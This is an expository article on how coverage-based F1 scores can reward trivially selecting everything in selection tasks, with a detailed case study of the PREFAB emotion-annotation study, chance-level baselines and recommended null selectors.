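# How a coverage-based F1 score can reward trivial sampling, and why evaluations need an efficiency measure beside it

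## Selection tasks, coverage and the F1 score

In a selection task, a system called a selector picks part of a recording, stream or collection so that a person or another system can work on that part and skip the rest. The selector may be a large trained model or a rule as simple as "take every tenth second". Researchers usually evaluate a selector by comparing its picks with a reference marking of where the events of interest are. They often summarize the comparison with the F1 score, which rises as the selection covers more of the events and falls as it includes more of everything else. F1 is a sensible measure for many purposes, but when events are common, a selector that takes nearly everything can score about as well as one that chooses carefully.

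### Why selecting less matters

Emotion researchers often ask people to review a recording of something they did, such as playing a video game, and mark how they felt from moment to moment. Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026) estimate in *PREFAB* that this takes about twice as long as the original session. A selector that finds the moments worth marking saves the participant most of that time.

Video models have a similar problem with frames. To answer questions about a video, a model first turns each frame into tokens, the units it processes. *FrameScout* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 20-minute video sampled once a second. At 256 tokens per frame, its 1,200 frames come to about 307,000 tokens, but some current models accept only 32,000. Such a model has room for roughly 125 of the frames, so some method has to choose which ones to include.

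A detector in a plant or a hospital ward monitors sensor readings and selects the moments when someone should look. A detector that makes one decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, and if it raises a false alarm on 1% of them, staff get about 29 false alarms a day from that detector alone. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compares industrial detectors at a false-alarm rate fixed in advance, one that "a control room could staff". In intensive care, where alarms have no such limit, studies cited by *SigmaMedStat* (2026) found that 72% to 99% were false, and nurses under that load respond late or switch alarms off.

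A selector that picks everything misses nothing in any of these settings, but it is useless because the participant still marks the whole session, the video is still too long for the model, and the operator still has to check every reading. Part of a selector's purpose is to reduce the amount of material to be handled, and an evaluation that measures only what the selector found doesn't measure that reduction.

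### Precision, recall and F1

People usually make the reference marking, or ground truth, by hand. Its edges are often uncertain, since two annotators may disagree about when an event began. The prevalence, π, is the share of the material that the ground truth marks as belonging to events, and the selected share, q, is the share that the selector picks.

Each second of a recording (or each frame, or each document) then falls into one of four groups:

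- true positives (TP): picked, and inside an event
- false positives (FP): picked, but outside every event
- false negatives (FN): inside an event, but not picked
- true negatives (TN): outside every event, and not picked

Precision is the share of the selection that lies in the ground truth, P = TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of the ground truth that the selection covers, R = TP / (TP + FN). Both measures come from document retrieval in the 1950s. Neither is enough on its own, because selecting everything gives a recall of 1 and selecting only the most obvious second gives a precision of 1.

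F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two. If one document in 10,000 is relevant and a search system returns the whole collection, recall is 1 and precision is 0.0001. Their ordinary average is about 0.5, but F1 is about 0.0002.

Suppose events fill 70 seconds of a 100-second recording, so π = 0.70. A selector picks 70 seconds, so q = 0.70, and 59.5 of those seconds lie inside events. The other 10.5 are false positives. The selector misses 10.5 seconds of events and correctly skips the remaining 19.5 seconds, which are quiet. Precision is 59.5/70 = 0.85. Recall is the same because the picked total equals the event total, so F1 is also 0.85.

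Some users care more about missed events than about wasted picks, or the reverse. For them there is a weighted version, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, write as

Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1 this is F1. A larger β gives recall more weight relative to precision. When recall equals β times precision, the same small gain in either one raises the score by about the same amount.

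The choice of β can determine whether a careful selector scores higher than one that picks everything. On the 100-second recording, picking everything gives P = 0.70 and R = 1, so its F1 is 0.82. Its score rises to 0.92 with β = 2 and falls to 0.74 with β = 0.5. The careful selector scores 0.85 whatever β is, because its precision and recall are equal. It therefore ranks below picking everything under F2, but above it under F1 and F0.5.

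### Three things called coverage

Papers use "coverage" for counts that behave differently. Suppose, for example, that the 70 event seconds form five events of 14 seconds each.

**Overlap**, the count used so far, is the number of seconds or frames that the selection and the ground truth share. F1 computed from this count is called overlap F1. It penalizes over-selection because every selected second outside an event lowers precision.

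**Event recall** is the share of events that the selection touches, however briefly. On its own, it carries no such penalty. Some evaluations pair it with a precision that also counts in segments, where a false positive is an unbroken picked stretch that touches no event. This does not help much because lengthening a picked stretch never lowers the segment-wise score and often raises it, as Sørbø and Ruocco (2023) point out in *Navigating the Metric Maze*. A selector that picks the entire recording produces one long stretch that touches all five events, so it has no false segments and scores a perfect 1.

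**Whole-event credit**, usually called point adjustment, counts all 14 seconds of an event as found if the selector picked any one of them, before computing precision and recall in seconds. False positives still count, but against many more true positives than the selector picked.

The table applies these counts to three selectors: the careful one, assuming it touches every event; one that picks everything; and one that picks ten seconds, half of them wrong.

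| Selector | Seconds picked | Overlap F1 | Event recall | F1 with whole-event credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful selector, 59.5 seconds right | 70 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Everything | 100 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| One second in each event, five outside | 10 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The ten-second selection ranks last by overlap and first by whole-event credit. Either ranking can be reasonable, depending on the aim. If the aim is to recover the full extent of each event, ten seconds are too few, because even ten perfectly placed seconds would reach an overlap F1 of only 0.25. If one alert per event is enough to send somebody to look, the priority is to touch all five events, though an F1 of 0.97 is hard to defend when half the alerts were false. For that situation Sørbø and Ruocco prefer a composite score, the harmonic mean of event recall and ordinary precision in seconds. This score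 penalizes the false alerts, giving the ten-second selection 0.67 and the selector that picks everything 0.82.

Touching and overlap can also go into a single formula. Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, define the recall for one event as

α × existence reward + (1 − α) × overlap reward

The existence reward is 1 if the selection touches the event at all. The overlap reward grows with the portion of the event the selection covers, and can also depend on where in the event the overlap falls and how fragmented it is. The evaluator chooses α between 0 and 1 and averages the result over events, so a short event counts as much as a long one. Precision gets no existence reward, because Tatbul and colleagues consider mere contact too weak a standard for judging a prediction.

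In *Grammar of the Wave*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a coverage F1 of this kind in a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can find fog, frost and extreme cold in weather station records from a written description of each hazard. Fog lifts gradually, and a rule that requires a fixed degree of overlap would score a slightly misplaced boundary zero, the same as a missed event. They therefore match each predicted interval with a true one of the same type and measure the overlap. Coverage recall is the overlap divided by the length of the true interval, and coverage precision is the overlap divided by the length of the predicted interval. The coverage F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over the three hazards. They also report an F0.5, partly because a false alarm can set off an unnecessary emergency response.

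This measure's penalty for an overlong prediction depends on how much of the record the event fills. Wan and colleagues kept windows of data in which the event takes up between 10% and 80% of the time (at least 20% for extreme cold). A prediction that names the right hazard and spans the whole window has a coverage recall of 1 and a coverage precision equal to the event's share of the window. Its coverage F1 is 0.18 when the event fills 10% of the window and 0.89 when it fills 80%. At 80%, even the F0.5 is 0.83.

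For comparison, the best automated system in the study averaged 0.52 on coverage F1, and human data scientists working from the same descriptions averaged 0.70. The benchmark is probably less vulnerable to trivial sampling than the 80% case suggests. Most of its samples involve fog, where events are usually short compared with the record, and a selector that ignores the content would often name the wrong hazard. Random guessing scored 0.12, but the baselines do not include a whole-window prediction, which would show how much of a score can come from predicting long intervals.

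### What F1 leaves out

In selection tasks, F1 does not measure the work left after the selector has finished, and its precision term penalizes over-selection only weakly when events are common. On the 100-second recording, selecting the whole recording instead of the careful selection adds 30 seconds of work and eliminates the time saved, but lowers F1 by less than 0.03.

F1 leaves out the count of true negatives, which here is the quiet material that the selector correctly skipped. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) notes that this count can grow from zero until it includes almost all examples without changing precision, recall or F. If the example recording ran for another 900 quiet seconds and the careful selector skipped them all, the share of material it spared the user would rise from 30% to 93%, but its F1 would still be 0.85.

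Leaving out true negatives makes sense when events are rare, because a measure that includes them can make a worthless system look excellent. On the longer recording, for example, a selector that picks nothing classifies 93% of the seconds correctly. Sørbø and Ruocco count insensitivity to true negatives among the useful properties of a metric for anomaly detection. In document search, users don't care how many irrelevant pages were left unretrieved, but a person who has to annotate a recording does care how much of it they can skip.

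The selected share can be calculated from precision, recall and prevalence, since q = πR / P. It can't be calculated from F1 and prevalence alone, because F1 merges precision and recall into one number. A selector that picks 49 seconds of the original recording, all inside events, has P = 1 and R = 0.70, so its F1 is 0.82. Picking all 100 seconds gives the same F1, with P = 0.70 and R = 1.

The precision penalty is weak because of how F1 is calculated. On overlap, F1 is twice the shared seconds divided by the sum of picked seconds and event seconds. If a selector adds material of which a fraction h lies inside events, F1 rises whenever h is greater than half the current F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold is never higher than 0.5, so adding any stretch of which more than half belongs to events improves the score, regardless of the burden on the user.

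The careful selector's break-even point is 0.425. In the original recording, it left 30 seconds unpicked, of which 10.5 belong to events, a fraction of 0.35. This is just below break-even, so adding all 30 seconds lowers F1 only slightly. In the longer recording, the same 10.5 seconds are about 1% of the 930 unpicked seconds, and picking everything lowers F1 from 0.85 to 0.13.

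## A case: uniform sampling in an emotion annotation study

Moon and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which parts of a gaming session a player should annotate. Evenly spaced clips had the second-highest F1, but they covered almost the whole session, so they would have saved the player almost no time. These clips came last on time efficiency, which Moon and colleagues also measured.

### How PREFAB chooses clips

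PREFAB deals with arousal, which here means tension, excitement or readiness, as opposed to boredom or calm. Moon and colleagues built it so players would annotate only the moments around likely turning points in their arousal, instead of the whole session. It draws on the peak-end rule, the psychological finding that people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end.

PREFAB works in four steps:

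1. A neural network takes in the session three seconds at a time, as screen images, game logs and facts about the player such as age and gaming habits. For each segment it outputs a relative arousal value. In training, it learned to predict whether arousal rose, fell or stayed level between two segments one second apart.
2. These values form a curve. A peak finder marks the curve's high and low points, and a second rule adds places where the slope changes sharply.
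3. Each marked point becomes the center of a 5-second clip, and clips that overlap merge into a longer one.
4. The player annotates only these clips. PREFAB fills the gap after each clip with a straight line that continues the slope of the clip's second half.

The clips are five seconds long because people take one to three seconds to react to what they see and about three seconds to grasp a scene.

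### The recordings and the ground truth

The recordings come from a dataset that Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021) describe in *The Arousal video Game AnnotatIoN (AGAIN) Dataset*. They recruited 124 players online to play nine short games made for the study, three each of racing games, shooters and platformers. Players spent two minutes on each game, then watched the recording and moved a cursor up or down as arousal rose or fell. The scale had no upper or lower limit, so players could always mark a moment as more intense than anything before it. After removing faulty and highly unusual annotations, Melhart and colleagues had 995 sessions from 122 players.

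Moon and colleagues got the ground truth by running steps 2 and 3 on the curve each player had drawn. An event in this study is therefore a stretch of at least five seconds around a turning point in the player's own annotation.

This definition makes events very common. Moon and colleagues ran a peak finder from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, with its default settings. It therefore returned every point higher than its neighbors, so a tiny bump counted as much as a large swing. Widening each point to five seconds added a lot of event time. In the same dataset, Melhart and colleagues found that arousal moved by more than 10% in only about 23% of three-second windows. A turning point differs from a 10% change, but the contrast suggests that small bumps and the widening account for much of the event time.

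### Five methods and two measures

Moon and colleagues compared PREFAB with four other selectors:

- **Uniform** places points at equal intervals.
- **Random** places points blindly.
- **Rule-based** places points where the game score changes, because score was the logged feature whose changes tracked changes in arousal most closely.
- **Regression** uses PREFAB's network but trains it to predict absolute arousal values instead of rises and falls.

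Every point became a 5-second clip, as in PREFAB. For uniform and random sampling, Moon and colleagues set the number of points to the average number of turning points in that game's ground truth.

The F1 formula they print is the overlap F1 from the previous section. They define time efficiency (TE) as

TE = (total duration − selected duration) / total duration

This is 1 − q, the share of the session that the player can skip. The ground truth has a TE as well, since annotating only its events would also leave some of the session out. ΔTE is the average distance between the two:

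ΔTE = (1/N) Σ |TE of the ground truth − TE of the method|

The sum runs over the N recordings, and a lower value is better. If the ground truth leaves out 30% of a session and a method leaves out 10%, that session's gap is 0.20.

The table gives the F1 for each game, with the average ΔTE in the last row.

| Game | PREFAB | Uniform | Regression | Random | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApexSpeed | 0.648 | 0.611 | 0.575 | 0.502 | 0.557 |
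| Endless | 0.635 | 0.567 | 0.519 | 0.457 | 0.553 |
| Heist! | 0.637 | 0.590 | 0.561 | 0.500 | 0.331 |
| Pirates! | 0.685 | 0.622 | 0.602 | 0.506 | 0.359 |
| Run'N'Gun | 0.681 | 0.610 | 0.552 | 0.505 | 0.377 |
| Shootout | 0.656 | 0.632 | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.489 |
| Solid | 0.632 | 0.596 | 0.507 | 0.514 | 0.451 |
| TinyCars | 0.634 | 0.591 | 0.561 | 0.496 | 0.507 |
| TopDown | 0.663 | 0.597 | 0.582 | 0.505 | 0.331 |
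| **Mean F1** | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| **Mean ΔTE** | 0.138 | 0.310 | 0.197 | 0.154 | 0.241 |

Uniform came second on F1 in all nine games. It trailed PREFAB by 0.05 on average and by only 0.02 in Shootout, and it beat a trained network that had PREFAB's architecture. But Moon and colleagues report that uniform's TE was close to zero and its average ΔTE was more than twice PREFAB's. A reader who saw only the F1 scores might conclude that evenly spaced clips are nearly as good as PREFAB and much easier to produce.

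Moon and colleagues found the differences between all pairs of methods significant at p < 0.001. That adds little, because their tests imply roughly 10,000 scores per method in each game, but no game had more than 115 sessions. Many of the scores must come from the same sessions, so they are not independent evidence about how the methods would perform with new players.

F1 also gave a misleading ranking of the versions of PREFAB. Moon and colleagues tested the network on TopDown with and without two components: the facts about the player, and an extra training task of recognizing the overall shape of a session's arousal curve.

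| Version | F1 | TE | ΔTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 0.568 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Player facts only | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.325 |
| Extra task only | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.189 |
| Both (PREFAB) | 0.663 | 0.442 | 0.124 |

A developer who added the player facts first and checked only F1 would have seen it rise slightly, from 0.568 to 0.572. They would have missed that the share of the session a player could skip had fallen from 18% to 4%.

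### Equal numbers of clips, unequal amounts of time

Uniform and random sampling started from the same number of points, but uniform sampling selected more total time. Evenly spaced clips rarely overlap, so nearly every clip adds five new seconds. Random clips often overlap and merge, which leaves long stretches uncovered.

Suppose each method places 24 five-second clips in a two-minute session. Evenly spaced clips fill all 120 seconds. If the clips are placed at random, a given second has about a 115/120 chance of falling outside any one clip, and about a (115/120)²⁴ = 0.36 chance of falling outside all 24. Random clips therefore cover only about 64% of the session.

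Uniform's lead over random on F1 is therefore weak evidence about where to put clips, since neither method uses the content of the session and uniform selects more of it. Having both methods select the same number of seconds would have removed this advantage.

For the same reason, random is the better baseline for judging PREFAB's skill. Their ΔTE values are close (0.138 and 0.154), which suggests that neither selected far more than the other. PREFAB's F1 was higher by 0.12 to 0.18 in every game. A gap that large is reasonable evidence that PREFAB finds turning points better than chance, although an exact comparison would require both methods to select the same share.

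### Why too little coverage is a different problem

Moon and colleagues introduce ΔTE because they think F1 can be deceptively high when the selection covers almost the whole timeline, as it did with uniform sampling, or when it consists of a few narrow clips that happen to fall inside events.

They are right about covering too much, but a selection that covers too little can't get a high F1. Precision can't exceed 1, so F1 can't exceed 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall. Suppose events fill 83 seconds of a two-minute session and a selector picks three 5-second clips, all inside events. Precision is 1, but recall is 0.18 and F1 is only 0.31. To match uniform sampling's average F1 of 0.60, a selector with perfect precision would still have to cover 43% of the event time.

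F1 already penalizes a selector for picking too little, so it needs a second measure only for selectors that pick too much. ΔTE handled that case as Moon and colleagues intended.

### Scores that do not fit the formula

We can estimate how common events were from the TE figures. If uniform sampling left out almost nothing, its ΔTE of 0.310 is roughly the ground truth's own average TE, and events would fill about 69% of a session. At that prevalence, selecting everything gives an F1 of about 0.82 (the next section derives the formula).

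Two other results support a figure in this range. In the user study described below, the turning points in players' full annotations filled about 72% of a session. In TopDown, the version of PREFAB that used only player facts had an average TE of 0.043 and a ΔTE of 0.325. The ground truth's average TE can differ from 0.043 by at most 0.325, so it was at most 0.368, and events filled at least 63% of the time.

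The reported F1 scores are too low for this prevalence. Uniform covered nearly everything, so it should have scored close to 0.82, but it averaged 0.60 and never exceeded 0.632. Random averaged 0.50, but a blind selection of 60% of the session should score about 0.64. Random's ΔTE of 0.154 implies that it selected at least 54% of the session on average, and even 54% should score about 0.60.

Variation between sessions can't explain uniform sampling's low score. The F1 for selecting everything is at least the share of time that events fill, so its average over sessions of equal length is at least the average prevalence, 0.69.

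A lower prevalence would bring the calculated values close to the reported ones. If events filled half of a session, uniform clips covered 80% of the session and random clips covered half, the formula would give F1 scores of about 0.61 and 0.50, and uniform's gap in TE would be 0.30. But an 80% selection does not fit the description of uniform's TE as nearly zero, and a prevalence of one half conflicts with the figures from TopDown and the user study. The mismatch remains unexplained, though Moon and colleagues may have calculated F1 differently from the formula they print, or over different stretches of the recordings.

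Moon and colleagues did not include a selector that picks everything. If their formula and the 69% estimate are both right, that selector would have outscored PREFAB in every game, with 0.82 against PREFAB's average of 0.65. If the reported scores were calculated some other way, they can't be compared with 0.82. Running that selector through the same scoring code would have shown whether it outscores PREFAB. The ranking of the five methods is more reliable than the absolute scores, provided that the same code scored them all.

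### What a low ΔTE means

A method gets a low ΔTE by selecting about as much as the ground truth does, even if it selects the wrong parts. Random had the second-lowest average ΔTE, below both the regression network and the score-based rule. In Endless, it had the lowest, at 0.154 against 0.224 for PREFAB. Moon and colleagues call Random's result misleading and point to its poor F1.

An even simpler rule, always selecting the first 69% of the session, might have matched PREFAB's ΔTE of 0.138. Uniform clips take up about the same share of every session, so the standard deviation of uniform's gaps (about 0.18) mostly reflects how much the ground truth's TE varies from session to session. If that variation is roughly bell-shaped, the simpler rule would have a ΔTE of about 0.14.

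ΔTE also penalizes a method for saving more time than the ground truth would. If events fill 69% of a session and a selector picks 40% of the session, all of it inside events, its F1 is 0.73 and its TE is 0.60, because the player can skip 60% of the recording. The ground truth's TE is 0.31, so the selector's ΔTE is 0.29. That is almost as bad as uniform sampling's 0.31, although uniform sampling saves the player almost no time.

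This penalty makes sense if the goal is to reproduce the ground truth's selection as closely as possible, but TE itself is more informative if the goal is to save annotators' time. A later section compares TE with other efficiency measures. Moon and colleagues report TE for the versions of PREFAB in TopDown, but they give only ΔTE in the main comparison, so readers can't see how much time each method would have saved.

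### What happened when people used it

Moon and colleagues then tested PREFAB with 25 people, who each played TopDown three times. Each participant annotated one session in full, one with PREFAB's clips, and one with PREFAB's clips plus previews, which played each clip once before the participant annotated it. The order of the three conditions varied between participants. When participants later judged the accuracy of each curve, they did not know which method had produced it.

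PREFAB selected an average of 11.4 clips per session, totaling 83 seconds, or 68% of the session, for a TE of 0.32. Selecting clips from the turning points in the participants' full annotations would have given 87 seconds, for a TE of 0.28, and the difference was not statistically significant. Because of how events were defined, even a perfect predictor would have let participants skip only about 28% of a session.

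PREFAB's TE also varied much less than the ground truth's (a standard deviation of 0.04 compared with 0.18). Some participants' arousal curves had few turning points and others had many, but PREFAB selected about two thirds of the session for nearly everyone.

Previews then usually cancelled out the time saved. Watching every clip twice takes 2 × (1 − TE) of the session's length, which is less than full annotation only if TE is above 0.5. TE was above 0.5 in 3 of the 50 PREFAB sessions. Moon and colleagues say that total time with previews sometimes reached 136% of the session's length. This is exactly twice 68%, so it is probably the average doubled, and some sessions would have taken longer.

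PREFAB did somewhat better on the AGAIN recordings, where its TE was above 0.5 in 170 of 995 sessions. The share ranged from 12% in TopDown and Shootout to 25% in Endless. Moon and colleagues take this as a sign that time savings may be more common among a wider range of players. But in about five of every six sessions, annotating with previews would take at least as long as annotating everything.

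The participants still preferred the previews. The ratings below are averages on a five-point scale.

| | Full annotation | PREFAB, no previews | PREFAB with previews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time, as share of session | 100% | 68% | 136% |
| Mental load | 2.60 | 2.12 | 1.88 |
| Physical load | 2.08 | 1.52 | 1.40 |
| Confidence in own annotation | 3.52 | 3.36 | 4.40 |
| Perceived accuracy of the result | 3.96 | 3.08 | 3.76 |
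| Participants who chose it as best | 7 | 2 | 16 |

Only the version without previews saved time, and it was the least popular. Participants found it stressful to react to clips that started without context and often lasted less than six seconds. With previews, mental and physical load were significantly lower than for full annotation, and confidence was significantly higher. Only one participant complained that the previews took too long to be worth it.

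Moon and colleagues summarize this fairly in their abstract, writing that PREFAB reduces workload but only "conditionally" reduces the time burden. TE alone would not have revealed the difference, because it measures the length of the clips, which is the same with and without previews. TE also leaves out the effort of training PREFAB, which can't select anything until other players have annotated complete sessions. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that in a small project this may take more effort than the method saves.

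The evidence on quality is more limited. Participants rated the curves from the preview version slightly less accurate than those from full annotation. The difference was not significant, but a study of 25 people could easily miss a modest loss. Moon and colleagues also took the full annotations, kept only the stretches around turning points and filled in the rest by PREFAB's method. The rebuilt curves followed the originals fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The turning points came from the participants' own curves, so this test shows how well the gap-filling works when the selection is already correct. Moon and colleagues report no comparison with evenly spaced or random clips of the same total length. That comparison would show how much the choice of clips affects the quality of the finished curve.

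## Working out what a selector with no skill would score

An F1 of 0.65 is hard to interpret without knowing what a selector that ignores the content would score. For overlap F1, this chance level can be calculated from the prevalence and the selected share. For more complicated scoring rules, evaluators can estimate it by scoring such selectors, called null selectors, with the same code.

### The chance curve

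Suppose a selector picks a share q of a recording at random. Events fill a share π of the recording, so on average they also fill a share π of whatever the selector picks. Its expected precision is therefore π, however much it picks. Its expected recall is q, because a random 30% of the recording contains on average 30% of the event time. Putting both into the F1 formula gives

F1 = 2πq / (π + q)

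On the 100-second recording from the first section, where π = 0.70, a random pick of 70 seconds should score 0.70. The careful selector also picked 70 seconds and scored 0.85.

The formula gives the exact average when the selector always picks the same number of seconds, because the sum of picked and event seconds is then fixed and only the shared seconds vary between random picks.

Chance-level F1 rises with q, because recall grows while precision stays at π. It peaks when the selector takes everything, at 2π/(1 + π).

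| Prevalence π | F1 at q = 0.15 | F1 at q = 0.5 | F1 at q = 1 (select-all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| 0.17 | 0.159 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 0.5 | 0.231 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0.7 | 0.247 | 0.583 | 0.824 |
| 0.9 | 0.257 | 0.643 | 0.947 |

When events fill 5% of the material, select-all scores too low to be mistaken for a good selector, but when they fill 90%, it scores 0.947, and even a perfect selector could score only 0.053 higher.

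A budget limit keeps blind scores low, but it also lowers the best possible score. With π = 0.7 and q = 0.15, a selector that makes no mistakes scores only 0.35. At any selected share, a blind selector's F1 is the best possible F1 multiplied by π or q, whichever is larger, so here it gets 70% of the maximum.

For Fβ, the chance level is (1 + β²)πq / (β²π + q). It also rises with q for every β, so select-all is still the best blind strategy even when precision has more weight.

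### Checking the curve against a video benchmark

*VidSum-R1* (Goulas, Apostolidis and colleagues, 2026) reports random baselines for VideoXum, a benchmark for shortening videos. Each video has ten human-made summaries, and a system's F1 is its average agreement with the ten. For the random baseline, Goulas and colleagues gave every frame a random score, kept the top-scoring frames and averaged the F1 over 100 trials per video. They directly calculated the score for selecting every frame.

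| Share of frames picked | Chance curve at π = 0.17 | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.159 | 0.162 |
| 50% | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| 100% | 0.291 | 0.292 |

The prevalence of 0.17 is derived from the select-all score, so only the other two rows test the curve, and both agree with it to within 0.003. The benchmark's selection rule keeps slightly more than 15% of the frames, which may explain the small excess in the first row.

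Five earlier methods that aim for a 15% budget score between 0.213 and 0.235 on VideoXum. All of them beat a random 15% selection, so they have some skill at finding the right frames, but they score below select-all, which produces no summary. Even human summaries score 0.338, less than 0.05 above select-all.

The curve applies only if the selection is unrelated to where the events are, and a scoring procedure can itself create a connection between them. On Mr. HiSum, another video benchmark, Goulas and colleagues gave every frame the same score and got an F1 of 0.565 within a 15% budget. The curve can't exceed 0.26 at that share, whatever the prevalence. The benchmark's code divides each video into shots and packs shots into the budget, so the shot boundaries affect the result even when the scores contain no information. For rules of this kind, which the next section examines, an evaluator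 has to run the null selectors instead of relying on the formula.

### Why the best blind strategy is to take everything

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out how much a selector should pick to maximize F1. Suppose the selector gives each moment a calibrated probability of belonging to an event, so that, for example, 30% of the moments it rates at 0.3 belong to events. The best selection then contains every moment whose probability is at least half the highest F1 the selector can achieve.

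The proof extends the break-even rule from the first section:

1. Rank the moments from most to least probable and add them one at a time.
2. Adding a moment with probability h increases twice the shared time by 2h, on average, and the sum of picked and event time by 1. F1 therefore rises only if h is above the break-even point, half the current F1.
3. Probabilities fall along the list, so eventually the next moment fails this test. All later moments fail it too. F1 is then at its maximum, and the cutoff is half of that maximum.

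A selector whose best F1 is 0.6 should take every moment with at least a 30% chance of belonging to an event, even though most moments near that cutoff won't belong to one.

A selector with no information gives every moment the same probability, π. After it has picked a share q, half of its expected F1 is π × q/(π + q). This is always less than π, because q/(π + q) is less than 1. Every additional moment therefore passes the test, so the selector should take the whole recording. Lipton and colleagues prove that this holds at any prevalence above zero.

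Chzhen (2019), in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*, extends the rule to Fβ, for which the cutoff is the best score divided by 1 + β². The cutoff is four fifths of the best score under F0.5 but only a fifth under F2, so a selector tuned for F2 accepts any moment with at least a 20% chance of being right.

Lipton and colleagues found this behavior in a system that tagged biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853. They set a separate cutoff for each term to maximize the average F1 over all terms. For some rare terms the system had almost no useful information, possibly because an earlier processing step had discarded rare words. The best cutoffs for those terms were close to zero, so the system applied terms such as "Platypus" to more than a third of the test documents. The best F1 for "Platypus" was below 0.0005, but this was hard to see in an average over thousands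 of terms.

How an evaluator combines recordings matters for the same reason. If the evaluator averages the F1 scores of individual recordings, a blind selector scores highest by taking all of every recording. If the evaluator adds up the seconds from all recordings and computes a single F1, the selector scores highest by skipping any recording whose prevalence is below half of that F1.

Averaging also gives more weight to recordings with rare events. Lipton and colleagues give an example with two labels that applies equally to two recordings with prevalences of 0.5 and 0.1. Select-all scores 0.67 and 0.18, an average of 0.42. Perfect selection in the recording with rare events raises the average to 0.83, compared with 0.59 for perfect selection in the other recording.

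Developers who tune a cutoff on a small sample may not find that selecting everything scores best. If events are rare, a cutoff that selects only the top-ranked moment can get the highest F1 by luck. Lipton and colleagues estimate that this remains a risk until the sample has about (1 − π)/π² examples, where π is the fraction of examples that are events. When π = 0.01, that is 9,900 examples.

### The Dutch Draw baseline

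*The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes a baseline that works for many measures. A Dutch Draw classifier marks a random subset of a fixed size as positive and everything else as negative. The baseline is the classifier's highest expected score across all possible subset sizes.

| Measure | Best subset size | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Everything | 2π/(1 + π) |
| Recall | Everything | 1 |
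| Precision | Any size above zero | π |
| Accuracy | Everything if π is above 0.5, nothing if it is below | The larger of π and 1 − π |
| Balanced accuracy | Any size | 0.5 |
| Informedness, Cohen's kappa, Matthews coefficient | Any size for which the measure is defined | 0 |

The table shows that no recall score is impressive by itself, because a blind classifier already reaches the maximum.

The baseline also helps catch mistakes. The preprint *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) has a table of F1 baselines for eight public datasets, and all eight values match the formula. The text, however, gives 0.629 for a bank marketing dataset in which 11.7% of cases are positive. At that prevalence select-all scores 0.209, as the table shows, and 0.629 is the value for a heart disease dataset.

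In the published version, van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard models on the heart disease data. Patients with the disease made up 58% of the test set, so the F1 baseline was 0.735. A decision tree scored 0.727 and a nearest-neighbor model 0.710. They conclude that the decision tree should not be used.

That conclusion is too strong. The decision tree flagged about 48% of the patients, and 80% of those had the disease. Flagging the same number at random would have given a precision of 58% and an F1 of 0.53. The tree had clearly learned something, but it flagged too few patients to score well on F1. The test set also had only about 30 patients, so a difference of 0.008 from the baseline is not meaningful.

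A selector can have some skill and still get a lower F1 than the simpler method of selecting everything. To test for skill, evaluators should compare the selector with a random selection of the same size.

The problem occurs with complex models and large test sets too. Van de Bijl and colleagues also adapted six image-recognition networks to detect 40 facial attributes and tested them on 19,962 images. For 17 attributes, at least one network had a lower F1 than select-all. For five of those, including "wearing necklace" and "narrow eyes", all six did.

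*The Dutch Scaler Performance Indicator* (Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that no classifier ignoring the content can beat the Dutch Draw. The proof averages over every possible ordering of the data, but recordings have a natural order. If games usually become tense in their final minute, a selector that always takes the final minute can have a precision well above π without using the content. When events tend to occur at particular times, the evaluation needs a null selector that exploits that timing.

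### Choosing and running null selectors

No single null selector is enough, because each one detects a different problem.

| Null selector | What it reveals | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Select-all | How far the score rewards taking more | 1 |
| Select-none | How the code treats empty selections and recordings without events | 1 |
| Uniform spacing | What regular coverage scores without looking at the content | Several starting points |
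| Random at the same share | What the same amount of material scores when placed blindly | 100 or more |
| Shuffled ground truth | How much of the selector's score remains when the events belong to another time or recording | 100 or more |

Select-none, which never picks anything, should score zero on any recording that contains events. On a recording with no events, its F1 is 0/0, so the code has to assign a value by convention. If that value is 1, select-none gets a perfect score on every recording without events. If it is 0, a selector gets no credit for correctly picking nothing.

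A uniformly spaced selector needs to be scored from several starting points because the events may also be evenly spaced. If events occur every 30 seconds, a selector that samples every 30 seconds could hit or miss all of them, depending on where it starts.

A random selector should pick the same total number of seconds as the selector under test, in clips of similar length. Matching the number of clips is not enough, as the uniform and random baselines in the PREFAB study showed.

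An easy way to match both the amount and the clip lengths is to slide the selector's own picks along the recording by a random distance, wrapping anything that runs off the end back to the start. The picks then no longer correspond to the content. Sliding the ground truth instead has the same effect.

Another way to shuffle the ground truth is to swap in the events from a different recording of similar length and score the selections against those. This preserves any tendency for events to occur at certain times. If the selector scores much higher after swapping than after sliding, some of its score comes from picking times when events usually happen, regardless of what is in the recording.

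Evaluators should match the selected share separately for each recording and average the resulting scores. Using the average prevalence in the formula can give the wrong answer. If one recording has a prevalence of 0.1 and another 0.9, select-all scores 0.18 and 0.95, an average of 0.56. Applying the formula to their average prevalence of 0.5 gives 0.67 instead.

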